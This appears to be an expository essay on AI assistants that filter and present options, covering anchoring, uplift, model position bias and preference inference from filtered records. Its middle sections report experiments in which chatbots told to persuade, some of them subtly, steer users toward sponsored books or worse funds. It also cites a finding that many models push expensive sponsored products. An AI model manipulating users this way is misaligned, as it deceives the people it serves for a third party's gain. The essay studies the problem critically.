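The assistant alone would be right 57.1% of the time, so even mild anchoring eliminates the gain here. Donahue and colleagues prove that with full anchoring, the pair does worse than the assistant alone whenever the assistant offers at least two options but not all of them, no matter how accurate the person or the assistant is. A person who treats the assistant's list as the truth adds her own mistakes without correcting any of the assistant's.

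In simulations of partial anchoring with five options, the gain survived only when the anchoring was weak or the menu was short. If anchoring is strong, showing one option may be best. The person's and the assistant's errors can also be linked without anchoring, for example if both relied on the same misleading reviews.

Donahue and colleagues chose the values of w themselves, so their results don't show how strongly real people anchor. Song and colleagues assume that people don't anchor at all and see the menu as an unordered set, which they admit is almost certainly untrue. They therefore probably overestimate how much a filter helps when an assistant presents its menu as a ranked list.

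### One filter for many people

A designer whose users have different tastes could try to maximize *total welfare*, the average value people get from their picks, with each type of person weighted by how common it is. Song and colleagues prove that there is always a filter with no randomness that achieves this maximum. A random filter picks which menu to show at random, so its total welfare is a weighted average of the menus' total welfare. That average can't be higher than the total welfare of the best menu, so the designer loses nothing by always showing that menu.

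This holds only if the designer can choose that menu. Suppose the ranking is fixed at x1, x2, x3, the menu has two places, and only 1% of people value x1 or x2. Without random errors, the menu never includes anything the other 99% want. Such errors would sometimes put x3 on the menu, so they would raise total welfare.

Song and colleagues prove that finding the best menu is *NP-hard*, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Typical cases are manageable, though, and their program took under three minutes in every test, including those with 20 options and 720 types of people.

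The larger problem is that maximizing the total benefit to users can hurt a minority. If 99% of people share one ranking and 1% have completely different tastes, the menu with the highest total benefit serves the 99%. The 1% might have found something they liked in the full set, but they can't choose it from the filtered menu.

### Making sure that everyone gains

A filter achieves *uplift* if every type of person does better on average with the assistant than alone. Unlike complementarity, uplift doesn't involve a comparison to the assistant acting alone, because there is no shared right answer to judge the assistant against.

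Sometimes only a random filter can achieve uplift. In an example from Song and colleagues, the menu has two places, and three types of people value only x1, only x2 and only x3, respectively. People are so unsure of their tastes that they pick almost at random from whatever they see. Suppose the three types are equally common and there are 20 options, so a person choosing alone finds her favorite about 5% of the time.

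| Filter | Fans of x1 | Fans of x2 | Fans of x3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always x1 and x2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Noisy ranking that starts x1, x2, x3 | 38% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| Each pair of favorites a third of the time | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Any fixed menu leaves out at least one favorite, so some people get nothing. The noisy ranking, a Mallows model with the same accuracy as before, helps everyone but lowers the average because it sometimes shows options nobody wants. A designer who can choose the probabilities directly does better by rotating among the three pairs, which helps everyone equally without lowering the average.

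Randomness works here because these people so often fail to find their favorites by themselves. If each of them could find her favorite 90% of the time alone, no filter with two places could help all three types, because at least one of the three favorites would be missing at least a third of the time. Uplift is also an average. Someone who orders dinner every week will see her favorite often enough, but someone who chooses an apartment only once may get a menu without her favorite.

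Song and colleagues expect that a little randomness will often help a minority a great deal and harm everyone else only slightly, because people who dislike an unfamiliar option can usually ignore it. Their argument is informal, and it is strongest when people are good at recognizing what they dislike.

A longer menu can remove the need for randomness. If each person values only her favorite and at least one option is nobody's favorite, a menu of exactly the favorites achieves uplift and gives the highest total welfare of any fixed menu that achieves it. Alice and Bob's menu of x1 and x3 is an example. Uplift is also guaranteed for people who agree with the assistant about every option that has any value to them, if the assistant is as accurate as they are and the menu includes at least two options but leaves out at least one. In general, deciding whether uplift is possible is NP-hard, but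 checking whether a particular filter achieves it is much easier, at least for short menus.

The designer could also stop using one ranking for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training several reward models, each matched to a different part of the population. A reward model is a program that scores outputs by how much people would like them. An assistant could build a separate menu from each model. It would then have to work out which group a person belongs to, and anyone it put in the wrong group could get a menu made for someone else.

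### A simulated sushi menu

Song and colleagues tested their filters on about 5,000 people's rankings of five kinds of sushi, with each filter showing three of the five. People's tastes varied widely. The most common ranking belonged to only 126 people, and it took the 33 most common rankings to cover half the people.

One filter maximized total welfare, one maximized the number of people who gained, and one followed the most common ranking. At most levels of people's accuracy, the filter that maximized total welfare helped far fewer people than the other two. The filter that followed the most common ranking did fairly well on both total welfare and the number of people who gained, which is encouraging for designers who can't solve the harder problem of maximizing either one. Once people were accurate enough, making them more accurate reduced the share who gained from any of the filters,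 because a person who already knows what she wants has little to gain from a shorter menu and may lose her favorite option.

Requiring the assistant to help everyone may reduce total welfare only modestly. In a separate simulation with six options, this requirement lowered total welfare by at most about 3.5%, from 0.989 to 0.954.

Song and colleagues used real people's sushi rankings but simulated their choices, treating each ranking as the person's true one and adding Mallows noise to calculate what she would choose. They also gave every person's favorite the same value, every second choice the same slightly lower value, and so on. This treats someone who would happily eat any of the five the same as someone who will eat only tuna, although a menu without tuna is a much greater loss to the second person. A restaurant could test the filters properly by asking diners for their rankings in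 advance, randomly giving some the full menu and others the short one, and comparing the satisfaction of diners with similar tastes.

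## Ordering and describing the options that remain

Once a restaurant has settled on three kinds of sushi, someone still has to decide which to print first and what to write about each. Song and colleagues leave this step out because they treat a menu as an unordered set. But two menus with the same dishes can lead people to choose differently. Some people read only the top of a list, and some take the top item as a recommendation even if nobody meant it as one. People also compare options on whatever the descriptions mention, so listing calories instead of prices changes the comparison.

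Suppose each dish is the favorite of a third of the diners, and 30% of diners order the first dish without reading further. The first dish gets 30% + 70%/3 = 53% of the orders, and the others get 23% each. Anyone who looked only at the orders would think the first dish was more than twice as popular. Printing the dishes in random order would fix the statistics, since each dish would then get a third of the orders. But two-thirds of the hasty diners, or 20% of all diners, would still get a dish that wasn't their favorite.

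The top of a list isn't always the best position for an option. Research summarized in *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) found that shoppers look more often at the center of a display and at the middle shelves.

### Airline pilots and the top of the table

How far down a list people read depends on how much time they have. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator and had them choose where to land when they couldn't continue to their destination. A tablet showed a table of nearby airports. Eight pilots had a plain table with the nearest airport first. Another eight had one ranked by the AI, with up to three airports marked as recommended. The other sixteen had a system that also flagged possible problems at airports during normal flight, and half of them also got recommendations in the emergency.

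When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots tended to consider only the first airport in the table. After an engine failure, which was less urgent, they tended to consider the first few. When the destination airport closed and they had plenty of time, almost all came up with their own options.

In the airport closure scenario, Hamburg had shut down, and the AI ranked Hanover first without accounting for the many other planes that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the plain table. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The AI's top option was both listed first and marked as recommended, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of advice.

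Highlighting also influenced pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative. Many pilots considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. One said the red had made him look at Hanover instead.

Two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had set the AI's suggestions aside and reasoned for themselves. Two people are weak evidence, but this fits Donahue and colleagues' result that anchoring on an assistant's ordering of the options can cancel the benefit of a second opinion.

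### Placement and persuasion in the book experiment

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment that separately measured the effects of an assistant listing an option first and praising it. Three Princeton researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. They randomly designated one book in five as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

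Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Afterward, they tried to identify the promoted books. The last column of the table gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

| Condition | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
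|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored book first in the chatbot's list raised its share of choices to about 7 percentage points above chance, which was not significantly higher than its share on the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. In this experiment, the chatbot's wording had about five times as much effect as the book's position.

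Without instructions to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way. When told to persuade, they wrote on average 67 more words about each sponsored book, praised it, and connected it to the reader's tastes. They also attached caveats to the other books or dismissed them in a flat sentence. They rarely made outright false claims. Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives in these ways. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used. The models also praised sponsored books so consistently that the researchers couldn't tell how much the praise mattered.

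The warning and labels lowered sponsored picks by 5.7 points. That difference could be due to chance, but a true reduction of ten points is also plausible within the margins of error. Labels may help somewhat, but they left most of the effect in place. Telling the chatbot to be subtle made it less persuasive, but participants still picked sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict, and few could say which books it had promoted.

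At the end, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every condition preferred a dollar, so few of them can have cared much about their pick. People who care little are probably easier to steer. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which real shoppers can do.

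When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 3 points in the chatbot condition with neutral descriptions. It hardly changed among people who had used the search page.

Persuasion can also lead people to a plainly worse choice. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The effect was just as large when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also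 swayed people, but less.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Shoppers may pay more even when nobody has told the chatbot to promote anything. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people a budget of 15 euros to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them toward more expensive items.

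People who used any of the chatbots spent more than people who used ordinary search. The increase was largest with the modified ChatGPT, at over one euro on average. The products chatbot users bought were not rated higher on Amazon. Chatbot users found the task harder and trusted their tool less than search users did, so greater trust can't explain the extra spending.

Writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Zac and Gal give two explanations. The first is that Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favored established brands, which often cost more. The second is that the modified ChatGPT used slightly warmer language. When someone wanted a black T-shirt, for example, it wrote that a better one "might save you in the long run".

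The chatbots showed different products and also described them differently, so the comparison does not separate these effects. Star ratings are also a rough measure of quality, and a buyer who likes a brand may get something for the extra money. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason not to rely on distrust to protect people, because a shopper can doubt an assistant and still choose from the products it shows her.

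### The assistant's own position bias

A language model usually writes a shopper's menu from a longer list of products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose from such lists. They built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked models to buy one for a typical person. They randomized the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags.

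From these choices, they estimated a score for each product that adds up the effects of its position, price and other attributes. The chance that a model picks product j is

P(j) = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products.

If all eight products were identical except for position, their estimates imply the following chances.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
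|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

If position made no difference, every figure would be 12.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller could roughly double a product's price and keep its share by moving it from the bottom row to the top. Neither telling the models to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of product data helped much, though the list changed which positions the models favored.

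Updating the model can also change the results from the same store. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, told NerdWallet that models' preferences "change abruptly from one model to the next". Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, so a designer can't rely on its figures and has to test the model she uses.

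Position matters most when little else distinguishes the options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examined how AI agents choose between two software tools. When both listings were neutral, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude picked it only 21% of the time. These effects are far larger than the one in the book experiment. For one small OpenAI model, being listed first gave a tool an advantage of 72 percentage points when the listings were identical, but no advantage when a limit on what the tools could do decided the choice.

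Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found a milder version of the same pattern in GPT-4o, which picked the first of two products 56% of the time overall and about 65% of the time when the two were closely matched. They also measured how much sellers' claims influence a model's choice by raising a product's price until the model picked it only half the time. With GPT-4o, describing a product as a best seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price about 13% higher. Saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" offset a price 22% higher. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave no extra weight to the positive wording.

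So an assistant can favor a product because of its place in the search results or a phrase in its listing, even though neither the shopper nor the designer wanted it to. In the experiments, models chose one product, and the effect on a menu of five may be smaller. A product that slips from first to second still makes the menu, so order matters mainly for products near the cutoff.

### Which facts to show about each option

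A short description leaves out most of the information the assistant has. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case but can show a person only a few. The person knows how common each feature is, guesses the missing ones and then decides. The algorithm is designed to help her decide well.

The reader's guesses depend on whether she infers anything from the algorithm's selection of facts. A *naive* reader uses only the facts she sees, as if the algorithm had picked them for no particular reason. A *sophisticated* reader knows the algorithm's rule, so she can also infer something from a fact's absence.

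Suppose 95% of apartments have working heating, half have a balcony, and the assistant can mention only one of these features. An assistant that had to mention the same feature for every apartment would choose the balcony, because heating is so common that readers can safely assume it. But if the assistant can adapt to each apartment, it should mention whatever would surprise the reader most. Guo and Spiess measure surprise as

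surprise = (x − p)²,

where p is the share of apartments with the feature, and x is 1 if this apartment has it and 0 if it doesn't. For an apartment with a balcony but no heating, the surprise is (0 − 0.95)² = 0.90 for the heating and (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for the balcony, so the assistant should mention the heating. They prove that showing the largest surprises is best for naive readers when the features are independent yes-or-no facts and the goal is for readers to guess all of them as accurately as possible.

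If the assistant mentions only the balcony, a sophisticated reader can conclude that the heating works, because the assistant would have mentioned broken heating. A naive reader still thinks there is a 5% chance that the heating is broken.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a house may need a $1,000 window repair and a $9,000 roof repair. Each has an independent 50% chance of being needed, and the assistant can show only one of the costs. If it uses a clever rule to choose which one to show, a sophisticated reader can infer both.

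| Window | Roof | What the assistant shows | What a sophisticated reader infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Roof: $0 | Window: $0 |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | Roof: $9,000 | Window: $1,000 |
| $0 | $9,000 | Window: $0 | Roof: $9,000 |
| $1,000 | $0 | Window: $1,000 | Roof: $0 |

A naive reader who sees "Window: $0" guesses that the roof will cost the average, $4,500, when it will actually cost $9,000. This rule is perfect for the other reader, but it gives the naive reader an average squared error of 10.25, with costs in thousands of dollars. Her error would be 0.25 if the assistant always showed the roof.

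Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. A sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under the same rule, and few people could learn a rule like the one in the table. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, even if the assistant can show only one fact. For naive readers, a program can try every small selection. If the assistant can show at most three of 43 facts, there are 13,288 possible selections.

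They tested a faster method on data from about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. It adds one fact at a time, choosing whichever most improves a naive reader's guesses about that home, and stops when no further fact helps. With up to ten facts, it cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, which is possible because a true fact can mislead. If a home is unusually cheap for its size, for example, learning the size may lead a buyer to expect too high a price.

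The readers in this test were simulated, and the result depends on the algorithm's goal matching the reader's. A landlord's assistant could mention the balcony and leave out the heating because the heating is broken. The description would be true, but a naive reader would assume that the heating works.

### Rules for the designer

If the assistant has good reason to think one option is best, it should put that option first, since hurried people may read no further. It should also state how the list is ordered, such as "nearest first", so that people don't mistake a sorted list for advice. For important decisions that aren't urgent, the assistant should show the facts before its own ranking. The airline pilots who caught the AI's mistake had reasoned for themselves, and several pilots suggested that the AI hold back its recommendations until pilots had made their own decision.

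When two options are about equally good, the assistant should randomize their order for each person. The designer should separately check the model that builds the menu for position bias, because position influences models most when options are similar. One way is to have the model compare the options in both orders and treat them as tied if its choice changes. Averages alone can hide the bias because, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, a model that always picks the first of two options will choose each one half the time if the order alternates, which looks the same as having no preference. The designer should repeat the check whenever the model changes, since an update flipped Gemini's preference.

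Descriptions should cover the same main attributes for every option, in the same units and at similar length. In the book experiment, longer descriptions of sponsored books and caveats given only for the others were signs of persuasion that a designer can count. Each description should also include the option's most unusual feature, especially if it is bad, as the apartment example suggests. The remaining facts should stay one tap away, because the assistant may be wrong about which ones matter. The designer can remove sellers' slogans from listings before a model ranks the products, since the wording alone can be worth a fifth of the price.

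Sponsored items are safest outside the menu, in a separate space that the assistant doesn't write about. Labels alone offer little protection, judging by the book experiment and the bank's chatbot. Designers also can't assume that a model will favor the shopper's interests. Landes reports in *Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers* that researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington found 15 of 23 language models recommending expensive sponsored products over cheaper alternatives. If a company insists on including sponsored items in the menu, it should withhold their sponsored status from the model that ranks and describes the options, and add the labels afterward.

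## Reading a person's preferences from records of filtered menus

After a month, the designer of the delivery app wants to work out the man's tastes from the record of his orders. On Monday the menu offered lentil soup and a grain bowl, and he picked the soup. She can conclude that he preferred the soup to the bowl that evening, but nothing about the cheeseburger, which wasn't on the menu. She can't even be sure that he likes soup, because he may only have disliked it less than the bowl.

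How often a person orders a dish depends on how much they like it, how often the app showed it, and which dishes the app showed beside it, so order counts alone don't measure their preferences.

### The logit model

Researchers usually separate these influences with the *logit model*. It gives each option i a positive weight wᵢ, and the chance that a person picks option i from a menu M is

P(i from M) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all options on M).

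If wᵢ = exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the option's score, this is the formula Allouah and colleagues fitted to AI shoppers. It describes someone who adds a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each score and picks the option with the highest total.

In this model, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options is the same on every menu that contains both, as it was for the simulated people in the study by Straitouri, Wang and colleagues. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It lets the designer combine records from different menus.

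### One hundred sessions

Suppose dishes A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 1, so the man picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time from the full set. The app shows only B and C in 80 of 100 sessions, chosen at random, and all three dishes in the other 20. The expected picks are as follows.

| Menu | Sessions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 80 | not shown | 60 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
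| Total picks | 100 | 12 | 66 | 22 |
| Picks per showing | | 60% | 66% | 22% |

The raw counts put his favorite dish, A, last. Dividing by the number of showings moves A up to second, but B still leads because it usually competed only with C, the weakest dish. An assistant that ranked dishes by either figure would keep favoring B, and if it showed A even less as a result, the next month's records would be even more misleading.

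Comparing dishes within each menu gives the right answer. He picked B three times as often as C on the short menu and A twice as often as B on the full one, so his weights for A, B and C are in the ratio 6:3:1. The designer can also weight each session by 1 divided by its menu's exposure, the probability that the app shows it. The full menu has an exposure of 0.2, so each of its sessions counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 20 sessions become 100, with 60 picks of A, 30 of B and 10 of C, which is what she would expect if he had always seen the full menu. Weighting only rescales the numbers here because every full-menu session gets the same weight, but it is essential when exposure differs from person to person.

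Both methods have only 20 sessions of evidence about A. By chance, he might easily pick A 8 or 16 times instead of 12, which would put the estimate at 40% or 80%.

If the app never shows A, no method can recover A's weight from the man's choices. He would pick B three times as often as C whether A's weight was 0.1 or 1,000. The designer could guess from similar dishes, but she would be relying on her idea of what is similar. The man may not know how much he would like A either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) argues that some patterns of consumption prevent people from discovering their tastes.

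### When the menu depends on the person

In that example, the man saw a randomly chosen menu. Most filters instead choose menus by predicting what a person will like. Because the menus then depend on the person's preferences, estimates of those preferences contain an error that *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) named *choice-set confounding*.

In their example, people choose a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick the dog 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Cat people see a menu of cat and dog three times out of four, and a menu of cat, dog and fish the rest of the time. For dog people, these chances are reversed. The expected results for 320 people are as follows.

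| Menu | Cat people | Dog people | Dogs picked | Share picking a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 20 | 180 | 140 | 70% |

From either menu, 62.5% of the population would pick a dog. But the menu with the fish went to more people who prefer dogs, so a designer who saw only the last column might conclude that a fish makes dogs more appealing. Comparing options within each menu doesn't help this time, because different kinds of people saw the two menus.

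The mistake is easy to make because real *context effects* exist, in which the other options on a menu change how much a person wants something. For example, some people choose a medium-priced wine because the list also has an expensive one. But Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounded menus can produce any pattern of picks, even if no individual is subject to context effects. This can happen if a different type of person sees each menu and has weights that match the picks made from it. A strange pattern of picks is therefore weak evidence of a context effect unless the designer knows how people got their menus.

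Ordinary accuracy tests can hide the problem. In a simulation with 20 items and 10,000 choices, Tomlinson and colleagues made the menus depend more and more on people's tastes. As they did, standard models became better at predicting new picks from menus made by the same filter and worse at predicting picks from random menus. A designer who tested her model only on the current filter's menus would think it was improving.

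### Weighting sessions and controlling for differences between people

*Inverse probability weighting* weights each session by 1 divided by the chance that this kind of person would see this menu. On the short pet menu, cat people get a weight of 1/0.75 = 4/3 and dog people a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The 60 cat people then count as 80 and the 60 dog people as 240, which restores the true mix of one to three. The weighted number of dogs picked is 15 × 4/3 + 45 × 4 = 200 out of 320, or 62.5%. The same calculation for the longer menu also gives 62.5%.

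This correction requires that every kind of person has some chance of seeing every menu in the data. If the app never showed dog people the short menu, no weighting could correct for their absence from that menu's data. The designer also has to know everything about a person that influenced both the menu and the pick. A company can usually meet this condition for its own filter by recording the filter's inputs or, better, the exposure of each menu. The condition is much harder to meet when people assemble their own menus by browsing an online store.

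*Regression controls* put facts about the person into the choice model. The model then estimates separate preferences for cat people and dog people, and the designer averages them over the population. She can do this without knowing how the filter works, but only if the facts fully describe how people's tastes differ. A hotel site, for example, may know that a guest is traveling with two children but not that he can't stand street noise.

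Either correction can fail if the designer uses the wrong formula, for exposure in one case or for choices in the other. Combining the two works if the conditions for either one are met, but the estimates will vary more from sample to sample.

### Commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of confounding in surveys of San Francisco residents' travel that researchers had often used to test models of context effects. Among commuters who could drive alone, share a ride or take transit, 72% drove alone. Among those who could also bike, 83% drove alone. If this difference were a context effect, having the option to bike would make people want to drive.

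More plausibly, the two groups differed in other ways. The researchers who prepared the data worked out each person's options from facts about that person, using rules such as counting driving only for people with a license and a car in the household, and walking only for trips under four miles. A model that allowed for context effects fit the commuting data much better than a plain logit model. Once both models included facts about the commuters, the context model's remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The same happened with shopping trips. This doesn't rule out context effects among these travelers, but it removes most of the evidence for them.

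The results for hotels are less clear. Using search results and bookings from the travel site Expedia, Tomlinson and colleagues estimated how much guests cared about price, location, star rating, review score and promotions. When they weighted the searches by inverse exposure, their estimate of how much high prices deter guests fell sharply. Their explanation is that Expedia already shows people hotels in the right area and of the right standard, so guests often pick the cheapest. A designer who inferred preferences from these picks without adjusting for the filtering would overestimate how much people care about price and might fill a new menu with cheap hotels in bad locations.

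Apparent context effects remained strong in the hotel data even after controls for party size, length of stay and similar facts. The effects may be real, or these controls may not capture enough of what guests like. The weights were also approximate, because there were too many possible menus to estimate the exposure of each one. The researchers instead modeled only the average features of the hotels on each menu. They had no bookings from randomly chosen lists to check their results against.

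A designer who has no facts about people can look for clues in their menus. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped an online store's shoppers by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. This approach explained purchases better than a method that inferred the groups from purchases alone, but it works only for shoppers already in the records.

### How companies confound their own records

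A company that runs its own filter could avoid confounding by recording everything the filter uses. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how routine engineering brings the problem back. Suppose the delivery app's filter uses the time of day and whether a customer is vegetarian. To simplify the system, the engineers later drop the vegetarian field and train a new model on the old records. The old filter showed tofu mostly to vegetarians, who often ordered it, so the new model overestimates how much everyone else wants tofu.

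In the researchers' simulation of such a change, the click rate fell for a day and then recovered, because each day's model learned only from the previous day's records. The harm lasted longer in an A/B test, which runs two filters side by side to compare them. When both filters learned from shared records, the simpler one stayed confounded throughout the test. Training each filter on its own records fixed this but left each with less data. The engineers can also keep the vegetarian field while they estimate what people like, then average over it to build the simpler filter.

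Weighting sessions by recorded exposure can make estimates unstable. If a menu has an exposure of 1%, each of its sessions counts as 100, so a few unusual orders can change the whole estimate. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but restores some of the original bias.

### When nobody knows how the filter chose

Sometimes a designer inherits records from a filter whose rule is lost. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Kai Wang, 2026) shows what the designer can still learn from them. In its main example, half of a delivery app's customers prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. The app adds a third restaurant, Chiyo, whose expensive sushi nobody orders online. Sushi lovers see Chiyo 90% of the time and pizza lovers see it 10% of the time. Aki then gets 10% of the orders on the menu without Chiyo and 90%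 on the menu with it, although half the customers would choose Aki from either menu.

Wang shows how to calculate the highest and lowest share that an option could have if every customer saw the same menu. The calculation assumes that each customer has a fixed ranking of the options, but it makes no assumptions about how the filter works. The lowest possible share is the fraction of all customers who picked the option from a menu that included every rival on the shared menu. The highest is 100% minus the fraction who passed it over for one of those rivals.

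Half of all customers picked Aki when Bella Napoli was also available, and the other half picked Bella Napoli when Aki was available, so Aki's share against Bella Napoli alone must be exactly 50%. With Chiyo on everyone's menu, Aki's share would be between 45% and 50%, so adding Chiyo can't increase it. Chiyo's own share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, because half the customers never saw it and might all have picked it.

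These limits can be wide. In the 100-session example, if a designer treated each session as a different customer and didn't know that the menus were random, the designer could say only that A's share of the full set was between 12% and 92%. If the app had never shown A, the range would be 0% to 100%.

Records from several cities can narrow the range to a single figure. Suppose that in one city, 5% of all orders are for Aki and 45% for Bella Napoli from the menu without Chiyo, while in another city these figures are 6% and 36%. Let p be the chance that the app shows this menu to someone who would pick Aki from it, and q the chance for someone who would pick Bella Napoli. Dividing the orders by these chances gives the restaurants' true shares, which must add up to 100% in each city:

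0.05/p + 0.45/q = 1

0.06/p + 0.36/q = 1

The solution is p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so Aki's true share is 50% in the first city and 60% in the second. The method requires the same filter in every city, and the filter may respond to people's tastes only through what they would pick from each menu. It also needs at least as many cities as there are options on the menu, with different tastes in each. Wang demonstrates it only on invented numbers.

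### Options that the person never considered

Even a perfect record of what the app displayed doesn't show what the person noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never saw the cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

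The same mistake can undo the correction in the 100-session example. Suppose the app showed all three dishes every time, but in 80 sessions the man didn't scroll down to A. A logit model that treated all 100 sessions as choices among three dishes would estimate shares of 12%, 66% and 22%, which are just the raw counts.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in *reward inference*, where a robot works out a person's goals from what she does. In their simulations, a person crossed a grid with patches of lava by the best route she had considered. The robot then inferred her goals with a wrong assumption about which routes she had considered. The table gives the robot's average loss compared with a robot that had the right assumption.

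| Routes the robot assumed she considered | She had considered the best route | She had not |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of those she considered | 0.04 | (impossible) |
| All of those she considered, plus others | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some of those she considered, plus others | −0.001 | 2.06 |

Most errors did not change the robot's behavior, and a few helped by making the robot more confident of the right answer. The average loss of 2.06 comes largely from a few disastrous cases, with losses of up to 24.7. In the worst of them, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

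A dinner order could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a woman notices only two dishes, both fried, and picks the less greasy one. If the assistant believes she chose it over three lighter dishes, it will conclude that she wants greasy food. If it also counts the greasier dish she rejected, it has some evidence that she was avoiding grease.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. Their evidence comes from simulated people choosing routes through toy grids, and the sets of routes were mostly drawn at random. The advice also guards only against the worst errors, since assuming that the man had considered all three dishes produced the wrong shares above. An app can do better by recording which dishes appeared on his screen. With a soft filter, it should also allow for options elsewhere, because he may have compared the menu with a burger in another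 app.

### Learning how people choose

The logit model can also be wrong about how people choose. In this model, when a new option joins a menu, all the others lose the same proportion of their picks. The *exponomial* model uses a different distribution for the random errors, and in it weak options lose proportionally more than strong ones. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) compares the two models on options with scores of 3, 1 and 2.

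| Model | Menu | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | First two options | 88.1% | 11.9% | not shown |
| Logit | All three | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| Exponomial | All three | 70.2% | 5.3% | 24.5% |

A designer with records only from the menu of two couldn't tell which model was right. Krause and Oosterhuis built a method that estimates both people's preferences and the shape of the errors from the picks, instead of assuming a shape in advance. They tested it on 500 simulated users who chose from menus of four items.

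When the menus were random, the logit model ranked items almost perfectly even if its assumption about the errors was wrong, though its predicted percentages could be far off. The choice of model mattered more when some items always appeared beside popular rivals or always beside unpopular ones. In the hardest case, switching the same items from popular to unpopular rivals moved them by an average of 6.4 places in the logit model's ranking and 1.6 places in the new method's.

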